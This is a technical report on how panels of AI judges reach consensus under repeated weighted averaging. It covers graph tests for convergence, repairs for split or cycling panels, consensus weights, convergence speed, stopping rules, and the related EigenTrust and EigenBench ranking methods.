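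Here is a panel of five judges, none of whom gives any weight to its own score.

| Judge | Next score |
|---|---|
| P | the mean of Q's and R's |
| Q | P's |
| R | Q's |
| S | the mean of R's and T's |
| T | S's |

P, Q and R can all reach one another, as can S and T, so the components are {P, Q, R} and {S, T}. An arrow from R enters {S, T}, but no arrow enters {P, Q, R}, so {P, Q, R} is the panel's only closed group and is the root group.

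Starting from P, the levels are 0 for P, 1 for Q and 2 for R. The arrows from P to Q and from Q to R both give 0. The arrow from Q to P gives 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, and the arrow from R to P gives 2 + 1 − 0 = 3. The greatest common divisor of 0, 0, 2 and 3 is 1, so the panel passes, even though it has no judge that gives weight to its own score, which is what the usual shortcut looks for. If P started at 1 and the others at 0, all the scores would eventually settle at 0.4.

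If P stopped using Q's score and copied R's, the arrow from Q to P would disappear. The remaining numbers would be 0, 0 and 3, so the period would be 3 and the panel would fail the test. A single arrow can therefore decide the outcome even when it is not near a bottleneck in the graph.

Each step handles every judge and every arrow a fixed number of times, so the running time is linear in the number of judges plus the number of arrows. A panel of 100 judges who all see one another has 10,000 arrows, counting loops, and a laptop can check them all in a fraction of a second.

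Someone working in a spreadsheet can use the column form instead, squaring W repeatedly until a column is full (has no zeros) or the exponent passes n², where n is the number of judges. A full column stays full in all higher powers, so it doesn't matter that squaring skips some powers. If no column is full by the n²-th power, none ever will be, which follows from a bound by the mathematician Helmut Wielandt. For the five judges above, the columns of Q and R first fill in the fifth power, so three squarings, which give the eighth power, are enough. Replacing every positive entry with 1 after each squaring keeps very small products from rounding down to zero.

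The test takes this little computation only because W stays the same in every round. In *How to Decide Consensus?*, Blondel and Olshevsky (2012) consider panels whose matrix can be any member of a given set in each round. They prove that a computer can still decide whether every possible sequence of matrices leads to consensus, but that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases.

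### Where statements of the theorem go wrong

Some texts give the theorem only for strongly connected graphs, in which every judge reaches every other. A matrix with such a graph is *irreducible*, and any other weight matrix is *reducible*. Irreducible, aperiodic matrices lead to consensus, and DeGroot gave a version of this as another sufficient condition. But many reducible matrices do too. The five-judge panel is reducible, since S and T have no influence on the others, and so is any panel with a single fixed reference grader.

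*A Constraint Opinion Model* (2025) accidentally shows that agents can reach agreement without a strongly connected graph. It states the result for strongly connected, aperiodic graphs and illustrates it with two agents. Agent 1 starts at 0.3 and gives all its weight to itself, while agent 2 starts at 0.6 and gives 0.8 to agent 1 and 0.2 to itself. The paper describes the matrix as strongly connected, but it isn't, because agent 1 gives no weight to agent 2. Agent 2 still moves to 0.36, then 0.312, and approaches 0.3, so the agents do converge, though not for the reason the paper gives. Strong connectivity, also called irreducibility, ensures that every judge's first score counts toward the verdict, which a designer may well want even though agreement doesn't require it.

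Mistakes about the period are harder to spot because they depend on which components someone checks for cycles. S and T form a component whose only cycle has length 2, so a check that required period 1 in every component would reject the panel. But this cycle is harmless because S takes half its score from R each round, which halves the weight of S and T's initial scores every two rounds. Similarly, in any group of followers, at least one judge takes some of its score from outside the group, so the group's initial scores fade however they circulate within it.

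The opposite mistake is to compute one period for the whole graph. Suppose that A and B copy each other, and a third judge, F, averages its own score with A's. F's loop has length 1, so the greatest common divisor of all the cycle lengths in the graph is 1. But F doesn't influence A and B, so they keep swapping scores. One judge that gives weight to its own score is enough to make a strongly connected graph aperiodic. In any other panel, that judge must belong to the root group.

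Control engineers often state the theorem with a spanning tree as the only condition, where "spanning tree" is their usual name for a spanning arborescence. Ren and Beard's *Consensus of Information Under Dynamically Changing Interaction Topologies* proves that, for a fixed graph and fixed weights, their scheme reaches consensus if and only if the graph has a spanning tree. The result is correct because their update formula gives each agent's own value a positive weight. That assumption is in the definition of the scheme, not in the theorem, so a reader who copies only the theorem will miss it.

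A spanning tree is also enough in continuous time, where agents move steadily toward the agents they hear instead of revising in rounds. Over any short interval, an agent covers only part of the distance and so keeps part of its old value, which has the same effect as own weight. In an example from the *Consensus* chapter, five agents start at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Agents 1 and 2 hear only each other, and the other three hear them directly or through other agents. In continuous time, all five converge to 1.5, the average of the first two agents' starting values.

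If the same five agents revised their scores in rounds, as AI judges do, and each adopted the mean of the scores it received, agents 1 and 2 would swap their scores of 1 and 2 indefinitely.

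## Panels that never agree, and what repairs them

A panel fails the test when its root group has a period of 2 or more, or when it has more than one closed group. Designers can introduce either fault by accident. Having judges give a little weight to their own scores repairs a cycle but doesn't connect separate groups. Separate groups need a new link between them, and its direction can change the verdict completely.

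### Judges who trade scores

In the earlier example, the two judges swap scores every round, with A starting at 0.8 and B at 0.2. Their mean stays at 0.5, so a log of the mean alone would make the panel look steady. If the program reports A's score as the verdict, the answer gets 0.8 after an even number of rounds and 0.2 after an odd number.

If each judge now gives its own score a weight of 0.1 and the other's a weight of 0.9, the scores go to 0.26 and 0.74, then to 0.69 and 0.31. The judges still alternate in which one scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.48 to 0.38, and both scores approach 0.5. Each round multiplies the difference between them by −0.8. The *second eigenvalue*, which is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of W other than the 1 that every W has, is therefore 0.8. Disagreement halves about every ln 2 / (−ln 0.8) = 3.1 rounds. Yazici and colleagues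 compare this formula with real discussions among language models.

When each judge gives its own score weight w, each round multiplies the gap between their scores by 2w − 1. At w = 0.5 the two judges agree after one round. Raising w further slows agreement, and at w = 0.9 the gap again halves every 3.1 rounds, but the same judge now scores higher throughout.

Three judges who all see each other's scores converge instead of cycling, even if none gives its own score any weight. If they start at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and each adopts the mean of the other two scores, they move to 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65. This reverses their order and halves the range. The graph contains cycles of length 2 (A to B and back) and 3 (around all three), so its period is 1. In a panel of n such judges, every judge's distance from the mean changes sign and shrinks by a factor of n − 1 in each round, so larger panels settle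 faster. The factor is 1 only when n = 2, so the gap between two such judges never shrinks.

A panel with a chair and two members can also fail to agree. Suppose the chair starts at 0.8 and the members at 0.4 and 0.2. In each round, the chair adopts the mean of the members' previous scores, and each member adopts the chair's previous score. After one round the chair is at 0.3 and both members are at 0.8. After two rounds the chair is at 0.8 and both members are at 0.3, and these two states alternate forever. Wolitzky works through the same matrix of weights and shows that its third power equals the matrix itself. The panel's mean also alternates, between 0.63 and 0.47, so with a pass mark of 0.5 the answer passes or fails depending on when the program stops.

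Every route in the chair panel alternates between the chair and a member, so every cycle has even length. The same is true of any panel with two camps in which each judge reads only the other camp's scores. A designer who worries that models favour their own family might show each judge only the scores from a rival developer's models. This creates the same two-camp structure unless the judges also see their own last scores.

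Changing whom one member copies can be enough to stop the scores from cycling. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) compares the chair panel with one that differs only in that one member copies the other member instead of the chair. This adds a cycle of length 3 to the existing one of length 2, so the panel settles. From the same first scores, it ends at 0.52.

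Having judges give some weight to their own scores is the more dependable repair, but if only one judge does this, its first score counts for more in the final result. If A gives its own score a weight of 0.1 and B gives its own score none, A's first score counts for 53% of the result, and the two end at 0.516 instead of 0.5.

To avoid that side effect, a designer can replace W with the average of W and the identity matrix. Each judge's new score is then half its current score plus half the weighted average that W would have given it. This doesn't change the *consensus weights* π, the share that each initial score has in the final common score. These are the weights that W leaves unchanged, and the identity matrix leaves them unchanged too, so any weighted average of the two matrices does as well.

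A cycling panel has no final common score, but it still has such shares. *The forest consensus theorem* (Chebotarev and Agaev, 2013) describes what the shares mean in that case. For any W, each judge's average score over many rounds tends to a limit, and if every judge gives its own score some weight, the scores tend to the same limit. In the chair panel, the average of 0.3 and 0.8 is 0.55. When W is mixed with the identity matrix, the chair and both members also converge to 0.55.

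Averaging with the identity can slow panels that would have agreed without it. It turns an eigenvalue λ into (1 + λ)/2. An eigenvalue of −1 becomes 0, so the two swapping judges would agree after one round. But the three-judge panel from the start of the report has a second eigenvalue of 0.545, which would rise to 0.773, and its disagreement would halve every 2.7 rounds instead of every 1.1.

### Groups that never hear each other

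The panel in this example has five judges. A and B start at 0.9 and 0.7, and each adopts the mean of their two scores. C and D do the same from 0.3 and 0.1. E starts at 0.4 and adopts the mean of A's and C's scores. The pairs {A, B} and {C, D} are both closed groups, so the panel has no spanning root. Its log looks like this:

| Round | A | B | C | D | E | Largest move | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
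| 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |

The scores stop moving but stay apart, whereas in a cycling panel both the moves and the range stay above zero. Chebotarev and Agaev prove that a judge that hears several closed groups always ends strictly between the lowest and highest of their verdicts, unless those verdicts are equal. E's final score of 0.5 is not a compromise because, like the final score of the judge who heard two advocates, it depends only on how E weights the other judges' scores.

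A log like this doesn't prove that the graph is split, so the arrows have to be checked directly. Judges who stay anchored to their first scores, or who ignore scores far from their own, can produce the same log on a graph that passes the test. A panel that is converging slowly can also produce it if the log rounds small changes to zero.

A program's stopping rule determines whether it can detect the split. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a critic and a defender argue over whether a model's response is unsafe. The debate can end early if both sides reach the same risk band or if later turns become highly repetitive. A permanently split panel would also repeat itself, so a program with such a rule should record which condition ended the debate. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) instead has a language model rate how closely the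 agents' latest positions align after every round, and uses those ratings to decide when to stop. This kind of signal is better for telling a split from an agreement because it measures how far apart the agents are, not how much their positions have changed.

Many systems run a fixed number of rounds and then fall back on another method. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes an experiment by Xiong and colleagues in which, when communication ended without consensus, a separate judge did better than a majority vote. In the five-judge panel, the verdict would depend entirely on the fallback. With a pass mark of 0.5, the vote is two against two, and E, whose score no other judge uses, is at exactly 0.5.

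There is little direct evidence of how language models behave on either kind of faulty graph. Yazici and colleagues found that their agents typically converged, but they showed every agent its own previous response, told it in most runs how heavily to rely on that response, and drew random graphs dense enough that they were very likely to be connected. Their result is therefore no reason to expect models to converge when the graph lacks an arrow that convergence requires.

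### One new link and a new verdict

Adding a single arrow between the pairs is the smallest change that gives the panel a spanning root. Suppose C gives weights of 0.1 to A, 0.45 to itself and 0.45 to D. Then {C, D} is no longer closed, {A, B} becomes the root group, and all five judges' scores tend to 0.8.

The panel now agrees from every start, but C's and D's first scores no longer affect the verdict. Whether C and D both start at 0 or both start at 1, the verdict is the mean of A's and B's first scores. C gives a peer a weight of only 0.1, but it does so every round and gets no weight in return, so the influence of C's and D's first scores shrinks to zero.

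If A gives C the weight of 0.1 instead, everyone ends at 0.2. Both repairs add one arrow and pass the test, but from the same first scores, one produces a good mark and the other a bad one. The added link also determines whose first scores set the shared verdict, so a designer who adds it only because the test failed makes that choice without noticing.

The repaired panel is also slow to agree. The second eigenvalue is 0.95, so disagreement takes 13.5 rounds to halve. After five rounds A and B are at 0.8, while C has reached 0.36 and D 0.32. The range takes 50 rounds to fall below 0.05. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* reports that debates in earlier work typically ran for two to five rounds, and after so few rounds this panel is hard to tell from a split one. A weak one-way link can therefore leave the judges still disagreeing when the program stops, while one pair steadily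 loses its independence.

### Comparing the repairs

The table shows what five repairs do. The last two columns refer to the five-judge panel, with the first scores given above.

| Repair | Ends a cycle? | Joins closed groups? | Final scores | Disagreement halves every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of W and the identity | Yes | No | 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 | Never reaches zero |
| C gives A a weight of 0.1 | Not reliably | Yes | 0.8 | 13.5 rounds |
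| A and C give each other 0.1 | Not reliably | Yes | 0.505 | 7.0 rounds |
| Every judge gives 0.15 to the panel's mean | Yes | Yes | 0.500 | 4.3 rounds |
| Every judge gives 0.15 to a fixed reference grader | Yes | Yes | The reference score | 4.3 rounds |

Links in both directions keep every member of both pairs in the root group, so all four first scores count. The verdict then depends on the ratio of the two links. If C still gives A 0.1 but A gives C only 0.05, the verdict rises from 0.505 to 0.607. Making both links a hundred times weaker would leave it near 0.6, although the panel would need far more rounds to get there. So a designer can't limit the effect of a lopsided pair of links by making both weak.

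If every link runs both ways and each judge gives equal weight to every judge it reads, a judge's influence is proportional to its number of neighbours, as Golub and Jackson point out. Suppose the designer lets A and C read E, which already reads both of them, so that E now links the two. Counting their loops, A and C then have three neighbours each, while B, D and E have two. Their shares of the influence are 3/12 each for A and C and 2/12 each for the others, and the panel ends at 0.5.

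Making the links two-way keeps the period from exceeding 2, because each two-way link between different judges is a loop of length 2. It also brings a one-way ring of three judges to agreement, even when they give no weight to their own scores. It doesn't help every panel, though, because the two swapping judges and the chair panel already have two-way links and their scores still alternate.

**Giving everyone a small weight** is the method behind PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. *The PageRank Problem, Multi-Agent Consensus and Web Aggregation* (Ishii and Tempo, 2013) explains it with a surfer who follows links from page to page and occasionally jumps to a random page. The jumps are necessary because many pages can't be reached from others by links alone, and the split panel has the same problem. For judges, the method multiplies each row of W by 1 − m and divides the remaining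 weight m equally among all n judges. Every entry is then positive, so the panel has neither separate groups nor a cycle. To apply the added weight, each judge needs only the panel's current mean, not all n scores.

The usual choice for web pages is m = 0.15. The second eigenvalue can't exceed 1 − m, and Nussbaum (2003), in *Notes on the Second Eigenvalue of the Google Matrix*, proves that it equals 1 − m exactly if the original matrix had two or more closed groups. Rearranging the arrows inside the groups therefore can't speed up the final agreement between them. Only a larger m can, but Ishii and Tempo note that it also flattens the differences in influence that the original links expressed. At m = 1, every judge immediately adopts the plain mean of the first scores, 0.48 here, regardless of W.

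At the other extreme, as m shrinks toward zero, Agaev and Chebotarev (2016) prove in *Models of latent consensus* that the verdict tends to the plain mean of the scores at which the split panel would have stopped. In this example, that mean is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5)/5 = 0.5. This happens because jumps become rare, so the token that traces where a score came from has time to move into a closed group and stay there until the next jump. A group's share of the verdict is therefore the chance that a token placed on a random judge ends up in that group.

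This means that a follower's first score has no effect on the panel's result, but its presence adds weight to whichever judge it follows. If three more judges who read only A join the panel, the mean of the stopping points rises to 0.61, whatever their first scores were. A designer who uses this repair should check how many judges just repeat one source.

Agaev and Chebotarev also consider an extra agent, a *hub*, that exchanges scores with everybody. On an AI panel this could be a moderator. If the hub gives each judge the same weight as each judge gives the hub, its first score makes up 1/(n + 1) of the verdict on a panel of n judges, however small those weights are. For five judges that is one sixth. Starting the moderator at 0.5 because it looks neutral would therefore pull every verdict toward the middle. A hub that replaces its score with the judges' mean each round loses most of this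 influence when the judges give it little weight. If the hub starts at the mean of the judges' first scores, the verdict depends only on the judges' scores.

A hub that never updates acts as a fixed reference grader, and every judge's score converges to the grader's as long as at least one judge in each closed group reads it. If only A and C read it, each with a weight of 0.1, the panel still converges, and the remaining gap halves every 13.5 rounds, as it does with the one-way link. It is also easy to introduce a fixed grader by mistake, because a moderator becomes one if the program doesn't refresh its score.

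### Changing the first scores instead of the links

In their 2011 paper on the projection method, Agaev and Chebotarev consider a case where nobody may add links, because the agents decide for themselves whom to listen to. A coordinator can only adjust the opinions before the averaging starts.

Some first scores lead to agreement even on a graph with no spanning arborescence. Each closed group, if it is aperiodic, ends at a weighted average of its members' first scores, and the whole panel agrees exactly when those averages are equal. In the five-judge panel, the condition is A + B = C + D, and E's first score doesn't matter. For example, first scores of 0.9 and 0.1 for one pair and 0.6 and 0.4 for the other would bring everyone to 0.5. Chebotarev and Agaev give an example on a wider scale, in which a pair starting at 1 and 10 and a trio starting at 5, 7 and 9 all converge to 7. The pair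 reaches 7 because its second agent has twice the influence of its first.

In matrix form, the suitable starting points are all those of the form

x(0) = c **1** + (I − W) y

Here **1** is a column of ones, c is any number and y is any column of numbers. Repeated averaging removes the term (I − W) y and leaves every judge's score at c. Each closed group beyond the first adds one equation that the starting scores must satisfy. Scores from independent judges will hardly ever satisfy it exactly.

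The projection method therefore moves the first scores to the nearest point that does, where "nearest" means the smallest sum of squared changes. The judges then average with the original W. For the five-judge panel the steps are:

1. Compute each group's verdict, 0.8 for {A, B} and 0.2 for {C, D}. They differ by 0.6.
2. Lower A and B by 0.3 each and raise C and D by 0.3 each. The scores become 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, and E stays at 0.4.
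3. Run the discussion. Both pairs reach 0.5 after one round, and E follows one round later.

The shifts are equal because the two members of each pair have equal influence. In general, a member's score shifts in proportion to its share in its group's verdict, because changing a more influential score closes more of the gap.

The method also has to weigh the groups against each other. Agaev and Chebotarev prove that a group's weight is proportional to 1/Σπᵢ², where πᵢ is member i's share in the group's own verdict. This quantity is k for a group of k equally influential judges, and close to 1 for a group of any size in which one member holds nearly all the influence. In their worked example, a trio with shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 gets 59% of the final verdict, and a pair with shares of 0.4 and 0.6 gets 41%.

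Judges outside the closed groups have no effect on the projected verdict, however many there are. The three extra judges who read only A raised the verdict to 0.61 under the method that puts a small weight on everyone, but they leave the projected verdict at 0.5. This is a real advantage for a panel where somebody could easily add more copies of a follower.

The projection can push individual scores off the scale. If A to D first give scores of 0, 1, 0 and 0, it turns A's 0 into −0.25, although the final verdict of 0.25 is still on the scale. The choice of the nearest point also affects the verdict. Agaev and Chebotarev show that other ways of moving the scores into the same set make the panel agree on one chosen agent's first opinion, which they describe as concealing a dictatorship.

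When AI judges write reasons, a program can overwrite A's 0.9 with 0.6, but A's written rationale still supports 0.9, and a model that reads both may well return to its old score. The method is safer where a program does all the averaging. The program can then skip the rounds and compute the projected verdict directly from the first scores, which makes it clear that the coordinator is choosing how much each camp should count.

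## Which verdict the panel reaches, and how many rounds it takes

When a panel passes the test, its final score is a fixed weighted average of the judges' first scores. The weights depend only on W, so a designer can compute them before any judge has read the work. The number of rounds depends mainly on one eigenvalue of W.

### The weights behind the verdict

Since every row of W^t tends to the consensus weights π, every judge's score approaches

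final score = π₁ x₁(0) + π₂ x₂(0) + … + πₙ xₙ(0)

To find π without computing high powers of W, we look for a weighted average of the scores that a round of averaging leaves unchanged. If π W = π, then

π x(t+1) = π W x(t) = π x(t)

and the average with weights π is the same after every round as it was at the start. In the end all the judges have the same score, and the weights sum to 1, so the average must equal that score. Agaev and Chebotarev credit DeGroot with the proof that a panel sure to reach consensus has only one such π.

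For judges A, B and C, the condition π W = π consists of three equations, one for each column of W:

- π_A = 0.6 π_A + 0.3 π_B
- π_B = 0.4 π_A + 0.5 π_B + 0.5 π_C
- π_C = 0.2 π_B + 0.5 π_C

The first gives π_A = 0.75 π_B and the last gives π_C = 0.4 π_B. Since the weights sum to 1, they are 15/43, 20/43 and 8/43, or about 0.35, 0.47 and 0.19. The verdict is

(15 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.3) / 43 = 27.9 / 43 = 0.649

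The plain mean of the first scores is 0.600. It rises to 0.620 after one round and 0.633 after two, while the average with weights π stays at 0.649. A designer can therefore easily check a log by computing the π-weighted average after each round. If it drifts by more than rounding can explain, the judges are not averaging with that W.

Wolitzky calls these weights long-run influence and identifies them with eigenvector centrality, a measure of importance in which a node counts for more if important nodes point to it. The weight a judge receives from each listener therefore counts in proportion to that listener's own share. If all listeners counted equally, the column sums of W (0.9, 1.4 and 0.7) would give shares of 30%, 47% and 23%, but C's true share is only 19%.

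Column sums do show whether all judges have equal influence. Wolitzky states, without proof, that influence is equal exactly when every column of W sums to 1. This follows because setting every weight in π to 1/n reduces each equation in π W = π to the condition that a column sums to 1. A designer can therefore get the plain mean even though A and C give each other's scores no weight. If A and C each split their weight evenly between their own score and B's, and B splits its weight evenly between A's and C's, then all three columns sum to 1 and the panel ends at 0.600. Each judge has a third of the influence, including B, which gives its own score no weight.

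Judges outside the root group have weight zero. In the earlier panel of P, Q, R, S and T, the weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0. T copies S, and no other judge uses S's score, so π_S = π_T. S gives half its weight to T, so π_T is half of π_S, and both must be zero. S gives the other half to R, which adds nothing to R's weight because π_S is zero.

For a larger panel, a single matrix inversion does the work. Agaev and Chebotarev give a formula that amounts to computing

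(I + τ (I − W))⁻¹

for a large number τ, such as a million. If the panel has a spanning root, every row of the result is very close to π. If the rows differ, the panel has more than one closed group.

### Counting spanning arborescences

We can also compute π from the influence graph, which explains where a judge's influence comes from. The weight of a spanning arborescence is the product of the weights on its arrows. By the Markov chain tree theorem, a judge's consensus weight is proportional to the total weight of the arborescences rooted at that judge. Terrell Hill stated the theorem in 1966 for certain Markov chains in thermodynamics, and Leighton and Rivest proved it for all finite chains in 1986.

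The example panel has one arborescence for each root.

| Root | Arrows | Product |
|---|---|---|
| A | A to B, B to C | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
| B | B to A, B to C | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| C | C to B, B to A | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 |

The products are 0.15, 0.20 and 0.08, and dividing each by their sum, 0.43, gives the same fractions as before. In a graph with more arrows, a judge may be the root of several arborescences, in which case we add their products.

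To see why the theorem holds, take an arborescence rooted at judge j and add one arrow into j from another judge. Every judge now has exactly one incoming arrow, and j lies on the only cycle. We can undo this in two ways. Removing the arrow into j gives back an arborescence rooted at j. Removing the arrow by which the cycle leaves j, say toward judge i, gives an arborescence rooted at i. Both ways account for the same collection of drawings, so their total weights must be equal. Writing τ_j for the total weight of the arborescences rooted at j, this means

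τ_j × (1 − w_jj) = the sum of τ_i × w_ij over all the other judges i

which is the equation for column j in π W = π. For B, the left side is 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10, and the right side is 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.10.

The formula can be used to calculate how much influence a judge gains by giving less weight to the other judges' scores. Suppose C halves the weight it gives B, from 0.5 to 0.25, and adds the difference to the weight on its own score. The arborescences rooted at A and B both need an arrow into C, so their products halve to 0.075 and 0.10. The one rooted at C has no arrow into C and stays at 0.08. C's share rises from 19% to 31%, and the verdict falls from 0.649 to 0.594, although A and B give C no more weight than before. In general, if a judge divides all the weights it gives other judges by some number and keeps the rest for itself, the ratio of its share to the rest of the panel's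 combined share is multiplied by that number. The formula does not show whether the judges that give others the least weight are also the most accurate.

With two closed groups there are no spanning arborescences, so every sum is zero. Agaev and Chebotarev instead count forests with one tree for each closed group. Their worked example has a closed trio, a closed pair, and two followers. The two followers end with different opinions, although each takes the other's opinion into account. One draws 73% of its final opinion from the trio and 27% from the pair, while the other draws 36% from the trio and 64% from the pair.

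### How fast disagreement shrinks

For the example panel, the scores after t rounds are the verdict plus two patterns of disagreement. Each round multiplies the first pattern by 0.545 and the second by 0.055, the two smaller eigenvalues of W. The second pattern is practically gone after two rounds, so the first determines how quickly the judges agree. In the first pattern, A and C lie on opposite sides of the verdict and B lies close to it. Disagreement therefore lasts longest between A and C, which influence each other only through B. After seven rounds, A is 0.0034 above the verdict, B is 0.0005 below it and C is 0.0052 below it.

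If each round multiplies disagreement by |λ₂|, it halves after h rounds, where |λ₂|^h = 1/2. Solving for h gives

h = ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

With λ₂ = 0.545, h is about 1.14 rounds. The same reasoning estimates how long the range takes to fall from r to a chosen limit ε:

rounds ≈ ln(r/ε) / (−ln |λ₂|)

For a fall from 0.6 to 0.01, this is 4.09/0.607 = 6.7 rounds, so the range should drop below 0.01 in round 7. It does, going from 0.60 for the first scores to 0.33, 0.18, 0.098, 0.053, 0.029, 0.016 and then 0.009.

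The estimate is less accurate when the first scores contain much more or much less of the slow pattern than their range suggests. For the five-judge panel repaired with one weak link, it gives about 54 rounds for the range to fall from 0.8 to 0.05, while the panel needs 50. Disagreement can also shrink more slowly at first for matrices with certain repeated eigenvalues. These calculations assume exact averaging, so language models may converge at a different rate, which Yazici and colleagues measured.

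How quickly the judges converge and how much influence each one has are separate properties of W. In the equal-influence panel above, where B splits its weight between A and C, the eigenvalues other than 1 are 0.5 and −0.5, so disagreement halves every round. This is slightly faster than in the original panel, and the panel reaches a different verdict.

### When to stop

The panel can safely stop once the range of scores falls below a limit chosen in advance, because the final verdict always lies between the current highest and lowest scores. Any judge's score is therefore within one range of the verdict, and the midpoint of the highest and lowest scores is within half a range. These bounds hold for any weights, even ones that change from round to round, as long as every judge keeps averaging. In the example, the midpoint after seven rounds is 0.648, less than 0.001 from the verdict.

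If the panel only has to pass or fail an answer, it can stop sooner. Once all the scores are on the same side of the pass mark, averaging can't move the verdict to the other side. With a pass mark of 0.6, the example panel could stop after round 4, when the scores are 0.67, 0.65 and 0.62. Hu and colleagues use a statistical stopping rule for their judge debates instead.

Many numerical programs stop when the scores barely change between rounds. This test is unreliable when the second eigenvalue is near 1, because small changes can then continue for many rounds. Suppose two judges start at 0.9 and 0.3 and give each other a weight of only 0.005. Each score moves by 0.003 in the first round, so a program that stops when no score moves by more than 0.005 would stop there, with the scores still 0.594 apart. The judges would need 408 rounds in total to come within 0.01 of each other.

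When all the remaining disagreement follows one pattern with a positive eigenvalue λ, the distance between a judge's score and the shared verdict is λ/(1 − λ) times the size of the score's last change.

| Second eigenvalue | Rounds to halve disagreement | Rounds from a range of 0.6 to 0.01 | Distance left, in multiples of the last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.545 | 1.1 | 7 | 1.2 |
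| 0.8 | 3.1 | 19 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 80 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 69.0 | 408 | 99 |

A negative second eigenvalue is less misleading in this respect because the judges' scores overshoot the verdict and swing back. Their moves are therefore larger than the distance left.

A program also needs a maximum number of rounds, in case the panel fails the test. A reasonable maximum is the eigenvalue estimate plus a margin.

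### Exact agreement in a few rounds

If the judges use the same weight matrix W in every round, the gap between the highest and lowest scores usually shrinks toward zero without reaching it. The gap does reach zero if every eigenvalue of W other than 1 is zero, as when all the judges adopt the panel's mean or copy one lead judge. Designers have more ways to reach exact agreement if they can choose a different W for each round.

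*G Method and Finite-Time Consensus* (Păun, 2025) shows that 2^m agents can reach their exact mean in m rounds if their graph contains the edges of an m-dimensional cube. For four judges, the cube is a square. Suppose judges A, B, C and D start at 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. In round 1, A averages with B and C averages with D, which gives 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. In round 2, A averages with C and B averages with D, and all four reach 0.5. Eight judges need three rounds and sixteen need four, and each judge reads only one other score per round.

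Each round's graph has two closed groups, so a designer who tested the rounds separately would wrongly reject the schedule.

Judges can agree exactly on a score other than the plain mean. Păun multiplies three different four-by-four matrices and gets a matrix whose four rows are all (1/8, 1/8, 5/8, 1/8). If four judges used these matrices as their weights, one per round, the third judge's initial score would count for five eighths of the verdict. They would agree exactly after two rounds, because the product of the first two matrices applied already has identical rows.

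### One calculation instead of many rounds

If judges only average, the first scores and W determine all later scores, so further rounds add no information. In the example, three judges revising for seven rounds make 21 model calls after the initial three. Their scores end up close to 27.9/43, a value that a program can compute exactly from the first three scores and W.

The calculation also covers a panel that stops early. The scores after two rounds are W² x(0), and computing them takes no more model calls. A designer can also choose the weights π directly, without designing a W. Many matrices share the same π and differ only in how many rounds they take, which no longer matters once a program does the sum.

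When the judges write their own revisions, the designer doesn't know W exactly, but the formula still gives a baseline. We can fit W on some logged discussions, use it to predict the final scores in other discussions from their first scores, and compare the predictions with the actual final scores. If they match closely, the formula could replace the discussion. If they differ by more than the judges' ordinary noise, the judges did something other than average with those weights. For example, one judge may have noticed an invented court case and persuaded the rest. Only such a change could justify more rounds, and we need a reliable outside score to check whether it was an improvement.

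### Ranking models with the same eigenvector

The vector π can also be used when nobody revises a score. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) uses it to identify users who spread fake files on file-sharing networks. Each peer counts its satisfactory downloads from every other peer, subtracts the unsatisfactory ones, replaces negative totals with zero, and divides each total by their sum so that its row of W adds up to 1. A peer's global trust is the sum of the trust that other peers place in it, weighted by their own global trust. This is the equation π W = π, with π measuring trust instead of influence.

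Dishonest peers could subvert this by trusting only one another, forming a closed group. Kamvar and colleagues therefore have every peer give a share a of its trust to a few pre-trusted peers, who are known to be honest. The computation then converges because every peer leads to the pre-trusted ones, so there is only one closed group, and the pre-trusted peers' trust in themselves makes that group aperiodic. Kamvar and colleagues also write that the matrix becomes irreducible, but it need not, since a peer whom nobody trusts still can't be reached.

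The program stops when the trust values change little from one step to the next. This rule is sound here because, as with PageRank, the second eigenvalue can't exceed 1 − a. With a = 0.1, the remaining distance to the final values is at most nine times the last change. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the values settled in fewer than ten steps.

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff et al., 2025) applies the method to language models that judge each other's values. The inputs are a group of models, a set of everyday questions, and a "constitution", which is a list of criteria for a trait such as kindness. Two models answer a question, and a third uses the constitution to comment on each answer, then picks the better one or declares a tie. The judge isn't told which models wrote the answers, and those models aren't shown the criteria. Each judge sees every pair of answers in both orders, and if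 it picks a different answer when the order changes, the comparison counts as a tie.

A statistical model then turns these comparisons into a *trust matrix*, T. It fits one vector for what each judge looks for and another for how each model behaves, and how well the two match determines how often the judge prefers that model's answers. The entry of T in row i and column j is the estimated chance that judge i would pick model j's answer as the best of all. Every entry is positive, so T always passes the graph test. The trust scores are the vector t that solves t = t T. Chang and colleagues describe a rotating judgeship in which each judge hands its post to the model whose answer it likes best, and t gives the share of time that each model serves.

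EigenBench's weights t solve the same equation as a panel's consensus weights π, but they have a different use. A panel uses π to combine its judges' initial scores for a piece of work, x(0), into a single number, π x(0). EigenBench has no x(0), and t is itself the result, a ranking of the models. Its judges don't see each other's verdicts or move toward them. An entry of T records how highly one model rates another's answers, not how far one judge moves toward another's score, as in W. The weights t exist even if the models permanently disagree about which of them is kindest.

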